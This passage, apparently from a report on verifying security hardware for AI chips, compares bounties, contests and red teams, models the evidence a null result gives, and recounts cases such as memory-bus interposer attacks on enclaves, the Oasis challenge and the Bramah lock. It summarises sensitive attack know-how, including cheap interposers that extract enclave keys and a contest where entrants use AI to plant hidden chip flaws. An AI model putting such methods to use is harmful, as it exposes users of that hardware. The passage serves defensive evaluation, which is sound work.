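The searchers in these models choose only whether to search. An older branch of economics studies contests in which entrants also choose how hard to work, and it favours far fewer entrants. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) analyses research tournaments, where a sponsor pays for the best invention, and finds that for a large class of these the best number of competitors is two. A single entrant has nobody to beat, while each entrant after the second makes the others less likely to win and so less willing to invest. With so few places, the sponsor needs to fill them with the best people. The paper shows that ordinary auctions for the places generally fail to select them, and proposes a different kind of auction that does.

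Two entrants would be too few for most searches for flaws. The sponsor usually doesn't know where the flaws are, so it needs someone to look in the right place rather than two polished attacks on the same weakness.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the net result of these two effects using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Entrants competed in "rooms" of up to 20 people and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The number in each room varied largely by accident, for instance because some registrants didn't turn up, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. They had data on 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of room and problem.

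Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about five points, from a typical average of 283. Going from 15 to 20 competitors would lower the average by about 25 points, or 9 percent. The best score in the room fell less, because a larger group was more likely to include someone with an unusually good solution. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, this effect was large enough that extra competitors raised the best score.

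Breaking into a protected AI server would probably count as one of those problems, since it can involve machining, electronics and cryptography. Boudreau and colleagues' findings therefore give some support for using a large field on that kind of target and a small one for a routine check with known methods. But nearly all their rooms had between 15 and 20 people, and nobody had to buy equipment. A sponsor can't use the five-point loss to predict what would happen if it admitted 500 people to a three-month attack on a chip.

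Cash prizes seem to have mattered little at TopCoder. Only about a third of its contests offered them, and executives noticed little difference in performance in those that did. Entrants wanted a high public rating, which some employers looked at when hiring. A contest on security hardware could offer the same recognition, but someone would still have to pay for samples and laboratory time.

### What sponsors have paid per flaw

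Dividing the payments by the number of flaws gives very different prices for the programmes described earlier.

| Programme | What the sponsor paid for | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| **curl bounty, 2019–2026** | 87 confirmed software flaws | At least $1,150 |
| **Pwn2Own Ireland, 2026** | 98 unknown flaws in devices, without opening them | $12,900 |
| **RP2350 challenge, 2024** | 4 attacks on a chip, all requiring physical access | $20,000 |
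| **Azure Sphere challenge, 2020** | 16 rewarded reports on a device and its cloud service | $23,400 |

The flaws are too different for the table to serve as a ranking. It also leaves out the sponsors' staff, the equipment and the unpaid work of people who searched and found nothing. That work can take many hours. DARPA's FETT contest took over 13,000 hours to produce ten flaws. At an assumed $100 an hour, each flaw took over $130,000 worth of work. A sponsor that spent that amount on a red team at the same rate would get as many hours, but could direct them to the parts of the device that contestants had neglected.

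At an assumed $20,000 a month, ENISA's three person-months for a new smartcard chip would cost $60,000, whether the laboratory found ten flaws or none. The bounties in the table look cheap by comparison only because they all succeeded. Raspberry Pi paid no prize money during the many months its second challenge went without a winner, and it got correspondingly little in return.

The timing of finds also matters when deciding how long to run a bounty. Maillart and colleagues studied software programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). They found that the probability of finding a flaw declines as 1/*t*⁰·⁴, where *t* is the time since launch, according to the artificial-bugs paper by Gersbach and colleagues. On that curve, the rate in the tenth week is about 40 percent of the rate in the first, and a programme that runs twice as long finds only about 50 percent more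 flaws. One reason for the decline is that researchers move on to newer programmes.

Hardware bounties probably start more slowly than software bounties. A bounty hunter can begin testing a website within minutes but may spend the first month building a rig to test a chip. The first RP2350 challenge had no winner after 30 days and four by the end of the year. A sponsor that expected results in the first month, as in a software bounty, would have given up too early.

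The models apply to hardware better than the numbers do. People with low costs will still enter first, and a larger crowd will still bring more kinds of skill. But many physical attacks need costly equipment, so far fewer people will search without pay. Small software bounties are therefore poor evidence that a prize of the same size would get an enclosure or a chip properly tested.

### Planted flaws in chip designs

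A chip's design code describes its circuits before anyone manufactures them, so testers can examine it on an ordinary computer without destroying anything. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers and industry experts planted flaws modelled on real ones in the designs of two processors. The researchers call flaws that are especially hard to detect with existing verification tools "HardFails". In a public competition, Hack@DAC, 54 teams then spent three months looking for the planted flaws by running simulations and reading the code. The researchers also used one of the competition's flaws to build a software-only attack that took over the whole system remotely.

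Hack@DAC has run every year since. Intel organises it with two universities and the design-software company Synopsys, according to *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (Kanuparthi and Khattri, 2025). The organisers choose an open-source chip design, add the security features that a commercial chip would have, and plant flaws based on published ones. They repeat some flaws in several places to test whether a team's tools find every copy. Teams get two months to work remotely, and the best go on to a 48-hour final with professional verification tools.

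In the early years, many teams concentrated on what they knew best, such as the processor core or the encryption circuits, although the organisers had planted flaws throughout the design. Teams whose members could cover different areas generally did better than these specialists. Several universities returned year after year and gradually learned to examine a whole chip.

The scoring also affected the results organisers could expect. They gave more points for new detection tools at chip design conferences and more for working attacks at security conferences. Neither kind of contest scored teams solely on the number of flaws they found, so a team could reasonably spend a week on a tool instead of searching by hand.

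Different search methods tend to find different flaws. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe three of these contests, in which they attacked a design based on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They used simulation, mathematical checks of whether the design obeys stated rules, automatic warnings about suspicious code, language models, and fuzzing, which feeds a design large numbers of varied inputs. Their tables of typical findings list 15 distinct flaws in 18 entries, and 13 of the flaws appear under only one method.

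These are selected examples and may leave out other overlaps. Still, the pattern suggests that a sponsor should pay for a second method before paying for more hours of the first. The sponsor can require this in a red team's contract, but bounty hunters choose their own methods and can't see which ones others have tried.

Designs with planted flaws would also allow a direct comparison of the three formats. An organiser could plant flaws in one design, spend $300,000 each on a hired team, a closed contest and an open bounty, with no contact between them, and count the distinct flaws each group found. The comparison should include the organiser's own time and score serious flaws separately. Otherwise, a bounty that found 20 trivial flaws would look better than a team that found the one that exposes the key. This experiment would test only design review, and a separate one would have to cover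 laser attacks and enclosures.

### AI agents as searchers

AI has changed how people search chip designs for flaws. In the first years of Hack@DAC, teams read the code and ran simulations. Kanuparthi and Khattri saw teams begin to use mathematical checking and fuzzing from 2021. By 2025, most teams had spent two years using AI tools on every flaw they submitted, and most of the research teams had moved from public chatbots to language models they had trained themselves.

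Paria and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as their baseline. They divided the design into small parts, told the model what each part had to protect, and asked it to look for known types of weakness. It pointed to a setting that disabled a side-channel defence and to a path that exposed a secret key. It also wrote rules that conventional tools could test, so wrong guesses were easy to rule out. A language model also wrote tests that reproduced in simulation flaws the team had already described. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so these results underestimate what an agent can now do with a chip's source code.

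In the ten-team model, AI mainly lowers *c*. Suppose each search costs $20,000 for reading and analysis and $10,000 for laboratory work, and agents cut the first cost by 90 percent. A search then costs $12,000, and $300,000 pays for 25 of them. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 65 to 93 percent. The saving would be larger for a flaw that testers can confirm entirely in simulation, and smaller for an attack that needs two days on an ion beam.

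The weakest assumption in this calculation is that teams find flaws independently. Twenty-five teams that run the same model with similar instructions will probably miss many of the same flaws, so the last fifteen may add very little. A sponsor can reduce this overlap by using models from several developers and by giving some agents a different method or part of the chip. The sponsor of an open bounty can't control these choices, although entrants who have trained their own models may provide some variety.

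Cheaper searches also bring in more entries. Pwn2Own, for example, had to turn away working exploits. The sponsor then spends more of its money on checking entries. Design flaws are easier to check because an entrant can submit a test that fails on the flawed design, and the sponsor can run it automatically. Someone still has to decide whether the failure matters for security, and Paria and colleagues found that a test can also fail because of a mistake in the test or an unsupported configuration.

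Attackers can use the same tools to create flaws. Paria and colleagues describe the CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenge, in which entrants must use AI to insert hidden weaknesses into open-source chip designs and then exploit them. If inserting and exploiting such weaknesses becomes easy, buyers will have more reason to suspect that a supplier's chip contains a deliberate flaw. In the model, this raises *q* and makes every kind of search more worthwhile.

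If a chip's design is confidential, AI searches help its maker first, because the maker can give its own agents the source code while bounty hunters have only the finished chip. The maker should run these searches before it pays anyone else, since the agents can remove many of the easier flaws while changes are still cheap. The remaining flaws will be harder for outsiders to find. If each team's chance of success falls from 10 to 2 percent and a search still costs $30,000, ten teams together have only an 18 percent chance of finding a flaw, and the prize needed to attract them rises to $1.6 million. Each team would be risking $30,000 for about a one in 55 chance of winning that prize. Few independent researchers could afford the risk, so the maker would probably have to pay for the remaining laboratory work by the hour.

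## What it means when nobody breaks the device

As makers remove the easier flaws, more tests will end in a null result, meaning that nobody reports a successful break. A null result can be evidence of security but not proof, though sponsors will be tempted to advertise it as proof. The strength of the evidence depends on who tried, what they were able to attack and whether they would have told anyone if they had succeeded.

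### Schneier's case against cracking contests

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought an unclaimed prize was nearly worthless as evidence of security. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, he raised three objections to companies that offered as much as $1 million for breaking a firewall or a cipher and then treated the unclaimed prize as a sign of strength (Schneier, 1998).

One reason an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security is that contest rules are usually unfair to attackers. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and they count even a partial weakness as a finding. Most contests keep the algorithm secret and define a break arbitrarily. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL encryption algorithm offered a prize for decrypting a single file. Nobody won, although cryptographers have broken FEAL repeatedly by several methods.

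He also objected that nobody controls the analysis. The entrants may all have tried the same thing, or they may have been amateurs trying their luck.

Schneier's last objection was that prizes rarely attract the right people. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, which he considered too little even to read through the code. A $1 million prize would start to be interesting, but few companies could afford it. The analyst might also find nothing or lose to a faster rival, or the sponsor might refuse to pay. He concluded that people should trust a system based on how much analysis it has survived, and that contests seldom produce much analysis.

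Defenders of contests can accept that analysis is what counts and still argue that a test provides evidence if it produces and records a lot of analysis. Schneier himself made exceptions to his criticism of contests. He approved of the RSA company's challenges to factor large numbers, because researchers already wanted to work on that problem. He also offered $10,000 for the best outside criticism of his own cipher, Twofish, whether or not it broke the cipher.

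Raspberry Pi's first challenge supports both sides. Nobody claimed the prize for 30 days, even though the chip turned out to have at least five flaws. But skilled people did enter for a modest sum, partly because the chip's documentation was public and they could publish what they found.

The software-security expert Gary McGraw made a point similar to Schneier's in 2007. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, he compared security assessments to a "badness-o-meter", a dial whose best possible reading is "we don't know". But uncertainty is a matter of degree, and a sponsor can estimate how much a particular test has reduced it.

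### Putting numbers on a null result

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a device has a flaw after a test in which nobody reported one:

P(flaw | null) = P(flaw) × P(null | flaw) / [P(flaw) × P(null | flaw) + P(no flaw)]

P(null | flaw) is the chance that nobody would have broken the device even if it had a flaw. The final term assumes that a device without flaws always survives.

Suppose that before the test there is a 50 percent chance that the device has a flaw, and that ten serious attackers, working independently, would each have a 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that all ten would miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If none of them finds a flaw, the chance that one exists therefore falls from 50 to about 26 percent. The other rows of the table change one or two of these assumptions.

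| What happened among the ten attempts | Chance of a null result if a flaw exists | Chance of a flaw after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent, and every finder reports** | 35% | 26% |
| **Half of finders stay silent** | 60% | 37% |
| **30% of possible flaws are beyond every entrant's equipment** | 54% | 35% |
| **Both of these problems** | 72% | 42% |
| **All ten try exactly the same thing** | 90% | 47% |

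More entrants make it more likely that someone who finds a flaw will report it, but they don't help with flaws that nobody has the equipment to find. If a device is equally likely to be flawed or sound before the contest, and 30 percent of possible flaws are beyond everyone's equipment, then a flawed device has at least a 30 percent chance of producing a null result, however many people enter. After a null result, the chance that the device is flawed is still at least 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent.

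The Hacker News' *hardware security* page describes a July 2026 example in which Ledger Donjon used a laser to reset the password on Tangem cards, which store cryptocurrency keys and cannot receive software updates. The laboratory estimated that the attack needed about $250,000 of equipment. Many hobbyists with soldering irons could have attacked the card and found nothing to report, so their silence would not have shown that it could withstand a better-equipped attacker.

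The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks a complicated new chip is 90 percent likely to have a flaw will still put the chance at 76 percent after ten serious attempts to break it have failed. "Flaw" here means one that lets an attacker in the threat model break the device, since almost every device has flaws that a sufficiently rich attacker could exploit.

### Why counting entrants misleads

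Sponsors know how many people registered, so they tend to publish that number. Suppose 500 people register for a contest to break a device that has a 50 percent chance of having a flaw. If all 500 made serious, independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw if one exists, a null result would make a flaw almost impossible. If only ten were serious and each of the other 490 had a one in 10,000 chance, a null result would lower the chance of a flaw to 25 percent, compared with 26 percent from the ten serious attackers alone. So the 535 people who failed to break Morpheus in DARPA's contest could have amounted to anything from a handful of good attempts to several hundred.

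Hours are a better measure, but Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours have really done 1,000 hours of analysis. Suppose a device has five parts, and a flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. Ten entrants all examine the same two parts, and each has a 25 percent chance of finding a flaw if it is there. If the device has a flaw, each entrant still has a 10 percent chance of finding it. But if all ten find nothing, the chance that the device has a flaw now falls only to 38 percent, because nobody has examined the other three parts. Ten thousand more hours on the same two parts would barely change that figure.

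### Finders who keep quiet

Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could break into his house and steal a book. A burglar might get in, look around, and decide to come back when there was something more valuable to take. In *Re* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, a reader raised this as a separate objection to contests, arguing that some of the people good enough to win will say nothing, wait until the product ships, and use what they learned against its customers.

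Someone who finds a flaw can gain far more by keeping it secret and exploiting it later than by claiming an ordinary bounty. On 30 July 2026 a thief emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes and took about $70 million, according to The Hacker News. Galaxy Research linked the theft to Coldcard, a device that stores Bitcoin keys. A firmware mistake from March 2021 had made some of its keys predictable, so an attacker could guess keys and check them against public records without touching a device. The thief may have known about the flaw for days or for years.

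People have the strongest reason to hide the flaws that are worth most to an attacker, so it is unrealistic to assume that the same share of finders stays silent about every flaw. If 90 percent of finders would hide a particular flaw, ten serious attempts without a report lower the probability that it exists only from 50 to 47 percent. A null result is therefore better evidence against minor flaws than against disastrous ones.

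### The price of a working attack

If a sponsor can't show that a device has no flaws, it can try to show that breaking the device is expensive. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a flaw. Buyers could compare that cost with the value of what they need to protect. A system that costs $1,000 to break is good enough for $100 of valuables, unless the attacker can reuse the method ten times or more. Reuse is a serious problem for AI hardware, because if an attack costs $1 million to develop and works on 10,000 chips, the development cost is $100 per chip.

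A reward can put an upper limit on the cost to break a product. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a working attack. Schechter argued that a criminal could have bought the same attack for the same sum, so the cost to break is at most $20,000. This assumes that the finder would sell to anybody. A researcher may accept $20,000 from the maker, with the right to publish, but refuse much more from a criminal.

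To set a lower limit on the cost of breaking its product, the maker offers a reward for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Schechter reasoned that anyone able to find another flaw for less than the reward would have done so, and the maker could then claim that breaking the product costs at least that much. He also proposed starting with a low reward and raising it, so that the maker wouldn't overpay for easy flaws. Searchers who can find a flaw cheaply have to report it early, because somebody else could claim the reward while they wait for it to rise.

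The lower limit depends on searchers being confident that a flaw exists. Each team in the previous section spends $30,000 for a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that exists, so finding it would cost $300,000 on average. If a lone team thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the flaw exists, it expects to win once in 100 searches and won't start for a prize of less than $3 million. A $1 million prize could therefore remain unclaimed on a device that costs $300,000 to break.

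Researchers who doubt they can break a device may not try, even for a $1 million prize. A thief with the same doubts who hoped to gain $1 million would also stay away, so an unclaimed prize is still some evidence that the device deters such thieves. It is much weaker evidence about a government that would gain $100 million, or that has a copy of the confidential design and knows where to look. To provide similar evidence about these attackers, the prize would have to match what the break is worth to them, which no sponsor is likely to offer.

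Hardware also lets attackers practise in secret. Probing a bank's website may leave traces in the bank's logs, but an attacker can buy ten copies of a device and break them at home without leaving any. The maker may therefore see no attempts even when people are breaking the device. The attacker can perfect the method on the copies and use it only once, on the target.

Schechter wanted sponsors to accept anonymous reports, so that a middleman who bought an attack cheaply could resell it to the maker. That would help when the finder wants money, but not when a government wants the attack itself. His argument also requires the maker to repair every known flaw. If a flaw is in the silicon, the published attack still works, at its published cost, for as long as people use the old chips.

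### The Oasis challenge

A 2025 challenge tested secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is meant to keep a program's data secret even from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts the data when it leaves the chip for main memory, and it can also sign an attestation, a statement that identifies the program running inside the enclave for a remote user.

In autumn 2025 researchers published several cheap attacks on this encryption. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

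| Attack | Published | Hardware cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | Autumn 2025 | Under €50 | Extracted secrets from Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| **WireTap** | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key for forging Intel SGX attestations, also on DDR4 |
| **TEE.fail** | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Did the same on newer DDR5 servers, and also extracted signing keys from an AMD enclave |
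| **DDRop** | September 2026 | $159 | Made DDR5 servers keep outdated data, which allowed forged Intel TDX attestations |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of its authors work. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) counted only parts bought for a batch of ten and excluded research and assembly labour. The attackers also needed control of the server's software and brief physical access.

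Oasis, which runs a blockchain network, replied in the week of the first two disclosures that its most important systems were unaffected because they used the original version of Intel's SGX, which encrypts memory differently. It also pointed out that an attacker with a broken enclave would still have to join the network. A computer can join the group that manages the network's keys only after a vote. To join Sapphire, the part that runs private programs, an operator must be a validator and put up at least 5 million of the network's ROSE tokens. Oasis added further membership conditions after researchers privately warned it about the attacks.

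Oasis then placed a token equivalent to one bitcoin, worth roughly $100,000 at the time, under the control of a key inside Sapphire. Anyone who extracted the key by the end of 2025 could keep the money. The program could send withdrawals only to the company's own account, so a transfer anywhere else would show that someone had extracted the key.

This answered some of Schneier's complaints. The program's source code was public, and a winner could take the prize without asking a judge or giving a name. The company could not dispute a successful attack or delay the payment.

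The evidence also supports the technical claim about the original SGX. Newer SGX always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeats. The original version changed the result with every write, so it resists attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). An Intel paper, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), lists the replay of old data among the attacks that the original encryption blocked. DDRop relies on old data and affects only the newer designs. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), explains that Intel gave up these protections so that enclaves could use up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

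The rules did not exclude the new attacks, but none of them would have worked as published. The challenge showed confidence in an older design, which Intel has since discontinued, but provided no evidence about the newer designs that most servers use.

A different physical attack might have worked on the original SGX. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes how to watch the unencrypted addresses that a processor requests from memory. The order of these requests can sometimes reveal a secret, although careful programmers write cryptographic code to avoid this. But an outsider with the right equipment still needed a computer that belonged to the network. Oasis kept its membership restrictions during the challenge and acknowledged that this was not "a controlled experiment". Entrants could practise on an old PC but could not put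 the prize key on it. In effect, only the operators already admitted, and anyone who could get at their machines, could try a physical attack.

Oasis does not appear to have announced a winner. Suppose nine out of ten possible flaws in its enclaves required physical access to a member's computer, and no member tried. Even if an unlimited number of remote attackers found nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall only from 50 percent to 47 percent. Oasis reported more than 250,000 views of the bounty, but that number has almost no bearing on how many people could have attacked the hardware. Someone who broke an enclave could also have chosen to exploit whatever else the break exposed on the network instead of claiming the prize.

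### Thefts that leave no trace

Secret Network, another blockchain system, relied on one master key to protect its private data, and every validator held that key inside an SGX enclave. The network's tokens had a total market value of $57 million, yet Chuang and colleagues showed that they could get the key with less than $1,000 of hardware.

The comparison isn't exact, because the key gives access to private data rather than $57 million, and the hardware cost leaves out the researchers' time. But a thief who reads private data may leave no trace, so a lack of reported thefts would not show that the key was expensive to extract. Chuang and colleagues also showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum transactions, could use stolen secrets to trade ahead of its users undetected. A sponsor can learn from an unclaimed prize only if taking it leaves visible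 evidence, as moving the Oasis bitcoin would have done.

High cost estimates had made the physical attacks look less worrying. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of an interposer setup at about $170,000. They cut that cost to under $1,000 by using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that such attacks were outside the scope of its protections. In its guidance on encrypted memory, Intel advises users to find out who physically controls a machine before trusting it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that a software update cannot repair the memory encryption. The engineer argues that the guards and access controls of a large data centre still make the attack difficult, even though it takes only about 15 minutes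 once somebody is inside.

That defence fails when the attacker owns the data centre, as it would under an agreement to limit AI development. Chuang and colleagues ran AI-chip workloads outside the enclave while still passing Nvidia's attestation check. A test limited to remote attacks could not have ruled this out, even if every attack had failed.

### Planting flaws to measure the search

Besides attracting searchers, planted flaws can show a sponsor how good its testers are. The HardFails experiment used them this way for reviews of chip designs. If testers miss most of the planted flaws, their failure to find a real one is weak evidence that the device has none.

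Suppose the sponsor hides *m* flaws that are about as hard to find as the real ones it fears, and the testers find *k* of them. If every detection rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance of finding a similar real flaw is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2). With ten planted flaws and the same 50 percent starting estimate, the results are:

| Planted flaws found | Estimated chance of finding a similar real flaw | Chance of a real flaw if testers report none |
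|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8% | 48% |
| **5** | 50% | 33% |
| **7** | 67% | 25% |
| **10** | 92% | 8% |

A recent software bounty shows why this check is useful. The Tom's Hardware article *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reported on a prize for hacking a server known to be vulnerable. A hacker eventually won it, but until then, anyone who judged the server by the unclaimed prize would have thought it was safe.

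Sponsors can only plant the kinds of flaw they can think of. A laboratory could have caught every flaw planted in Infineon's chips and still missed EUCLEAK, because nobody would have thought to plant a timing leak in that calculation. If 30 percent of real flaws are of an unforeseen kind, a device still has a 26 percent chance of having a flaw, rather than 8 percent, after a laboratory catches all ten planted flaws and finds no others.

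Planted flaws are also a better test of how well entrants search than of whether they honestly report what they find. A thief who realises that a flaw is planted will report it, collect the money and keep quiet about a real one. Entrants can often identify a planted flaw by trying the attack on a unit bought from a shop, where it won't work. They can't do this before launch, when no such units exist, which is another advantage of testing early.

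### What each format can record

A dedicated red team can provide the most detailed null result. Its sponsor can mix a few altered devices into the samples, for example with a weak spot in the tamper-detecting mesh or a disabled sensor, to check whether the team finds the flaws. If the contract requires a log of the hours spent on each part, outsiders can estimate the chance of a miss for each part separately. The log would show, for instance, whether ten attempts had all gone into the same two parts.

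A buyer learns more from an attack-cost rating than from a statement that nobody broke the device. A team may find that a device can be opened only with two months of expert work and a $250,000 laboratory. On the scale that smartcard laboratories use, the team can report the lowest score of any attack it found and the classes of attack it ruled out. But the cost of interposers fell from $170,000 to $1,000, which shows that a rating can be far too high if nobody has tried to make the attack cheaper. The sponsor should pay somebody to look for a cheaper version after the first attack succeeds.

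In a closed contest, the organiser knows who the entrants are and supplies their devices, so it can plant the same flaws in every device and count how many entrants find each one. If 60 people make a real effort and only two find a flaw of moderate difficulty, the other 58 add little evidence that the device is secure when nobody breaks it. If the targets run in the cloud, as in DARPA's contest, the organiser can also record much of the activity automatically. Judges can rate the best incomplete attack, which would otherwise be left out of the results.

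The sponsor learns least from an open bounty, because it can count the devices sold but not the people who attacked them or the hours they spent. The sponsor can't plant flaws in a product that customers are buying, so it needs a separate, clearly marked batch or special test firmware. Paying strangers for logs would encourage some to invent them. The sponsor could pay only for logs that come with the damaged chip or the raw measurements, though these also take time to check.

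A prize for the best partial result avoids some of these problems. Project Eleven (2026) awarded one bitcoin for the largest attack by a quantum computer on the kind of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The winner, Lelli, recovered a 15-bit key, compared with 6 bits in an earlier demonstration. Bitcoin's keys have 256 bits, so an all-or-nothing prize would have produced another null result instead of a record that others can try to beat. A hardware sponsor could similarly reward whoever recovers the most bits of a key or needs the fewest measurements to do it.

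## What persuades observers who cannot judge the technology

An engineer can learn a lot from a log of failed attacks, but a minister, judge or voter usually can't tell whether the attacks were any good, so they have to assess the people and the procedure. Judges already do this with expert witnesses, for example by asking who paid for a chemical analysis that they can't repeat.

Observers without technical training can still ask who chose the attackers and what the attackers stood to gain. A rival manufacturer profits from a successful attack, while a laboratory paid by the maker may have a financial reason to fail. Observers can also check who decided what counted as a break and whether the sponsor published the rules before the first attack. A sponsor that has published embarrassing results before and acted on them is easier to believe when it reports that no attack succeeded.

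Good answers to these questions make it likely that a test was honest, but an honest test can still miss the attacks that matter. The observer needs a little help from an independent expert to judge whether somebody could seriously harm the device's users without winning anything under the rules.

Some people don't want to depend on experts at all. Adrian Aulbach, a critic of online voting, told Swissinfo that a Swiss popular initiative proposed to ban online voting for at least five years, and to lift the ban only if people without special technical knowledge could check the system. No sealed chip could meet that standard, so anyone who uses security hardware has to trust some experts.

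### What a large prize can signal

The maker of a weak device can call it secure as easily as the maker of a strong one. Offering a prize for breaking the device can support the claim, because a maker who knows the device is weak should expect to lose the money. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an action that supports a claim because it would be too expensive for someone whose claim was false.

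Suppose that customers' trust is worth *G* to such a maker, and that entrants have a probability *b* of breaking the weak device. If they fail, the maker keeps *G*. If they succeed, it loses that benefit and pays the prize *V*. On average, the bluff loses money only if:

*V* > *G* × (1 − *b*) / *b*

If trust is worth $1 million, the prize has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance that entrants break a weak device | Prize needed to deter a bluff |
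|---|---|
| **65%** | $538,000 |
| **35%** | $1.9 million |
| **5%** | $19 million |
| **1%** | $99 million |

Ten capable teams that each have a 10 percent chance of success would together have the 65 percent chance in the top row. If the maker writes rules that exclude the likeliest attacks, that combined chance might fall to 1 percent, and the prize would have to be more than 180 times as large to be equally convincing. Because everyone can see the prize but few people can estimate *b*, a maker who wants to bluff will advertise a large sum and narrow the scope.

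The prize must be larger still if customers pay before anyone breaks the device and they can't get refunds. The maker then keeps *G* whether or not someone breaks it, so *V* must exceed *G*/*b*, which is about $1.5 million in the top row.

Even a well-designed prize shows only that the maker is confident. A maker who overrates a weak device will offer the prize too. A small company with an excellent device may not have millions to put at risk, so buyers shouldn't hold the lack of a prize against it.

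### The Bramah lock

Victorian lockmakers liked prizes because buyers couldn't tell by looking at a lock whether it would stop a burglar. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) explains that buyers had also learned to distrust advertisements, and an attack by a skilled rival promised better evidence. In the most famous challenge, Joseph Bramah's London firm displayed a padlock in its window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that opened it. The display began in 1790, though *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006) dates it from 1801.

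The prize went unclaimed for half a century, although people knew Bramah's locks had weaknesses. Around 1817 one of the firm's employees apparently advertised that he could pick them for owners who had lost their keys. The firm made the challenge lock harder to pick, but Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* reprinted a reminder that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained how to pick such locks nearly twenty years before.

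Perhaps nobody had enough to gain. In 1837 another lockmaker, Thomas Parsons, offered 1,000 guineas in a similar challenge. Someone, presumably his competitor Charles Chubb, wrote on a surviving poster that it wasn't worth anyone's while to try, because people would not buy Parsons's locks anyway.

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 to sell the locks of Day & Newell, a New York company, so he had a strong motive to show that the famous British locks were worse. According to the article *Bramah’s ‘Challenge Lock’*, he and Bramah's firm signed an agreement before he tried to open its lock. It gave him 30 days and access only to the keyhole and the hasp. The original key had to work afterwards, to show that he had not forced the lock, and three arbitrators would judge the result.

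Hobbs opened the lock after 51 hours spread over 16 days, and the arbitrators ruled unanimously for him. Bramah's firm paid, but published a protest. The agreement was detailed but had not settled whether anyone could watch Hobbs work, and nobody did. The arbitrators had also given him a day to repair any damage before they tried the key. The key worked, but when the firm took the lock apart, it found that some moving parts had been bent and straightened again and that others were almost filed through.

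People drew very different conclusions from Hobbs's lock-picking. Alarmed bankers wrote to the newspapers. After Hobbs picked a Chubb lock in 25 minutes that July, the Bank of England replaced its own locks of that type with Day & Newell's. The Exhibition's jury on locks declined to say which were more secure. Price printed advice not to make too much of the feat, because no thief would ever have the facilities Hobbs had.

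Later burglaries support that advice. The thieves who robbed the South-Eastern Railway of bullion in 1855 copied the keys to its Chubb locks. In 1865 a gang in Cornhill, in the City of London, broke into a jeweller's safe by hammering metal wedges into its frame. The contests of the early 1850s had misled customers by excluding force, and Churchill argues that they also led makers to concentrate on locks and neglect safes.

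The contests failed to settle whose lock was best, but they helped lock sales. Chubb's sales roughly doubled between 1850–51 and 1860–61. The economy was growing too, but Churchill thinks the contests also made people regard their old locks as obsolete and buy new ones. National loyalty also affected opinions. When Chubb's foreman picked one of Hobbs's locks in 1854, the British press celebrated a victory over America. Most commentators ignored Hobbs's reply that the lock was a cheap model with a fault he had already made public.

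### Bitfi's "unhackable" wallet

In July 2018 John McAfee, best known for his antivirus software, promoted Bitfi's $120 cryptocurrency wallet as the "world's first unhackable device". Bitfi offered $100,000 to anyone who hacked it, according to *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet* (Reisinger, 2018). Bitfi wrote in its terms, quoted by a security researcher on rya.nc, that the programme was "not intended to help Bitfi to identify security vulnerabilities", because it already considered its security absolute. The aim was to show doubters that attacks were futile.

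Entrants had to buy a wallet, pay Bitfi extra to load it with coins, and then break into that wallet. The device was meant to work out its keys from the owner's passphrase each time it was used and never store them, so an entrant who took it apart might find nothing to steal. A researcher would have won nothing for discovering how a criminal could plant spying software through a false update, record a customer's passphrase and take the coins.

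On 31 July Bitfi raised the prize to $250,000 without widening the scope. This increased *V* but left *b* close to zero, so the increase cost the company almost nothing. Two days later a researcher known as OverSoft reported having full control of a device that still connected to Bitfi's service despite its altered firmware, according to The Next Web's *John McAfee’s ‘unhackable’ Bitcoin wallet (allegedly) got hacked* (2018).

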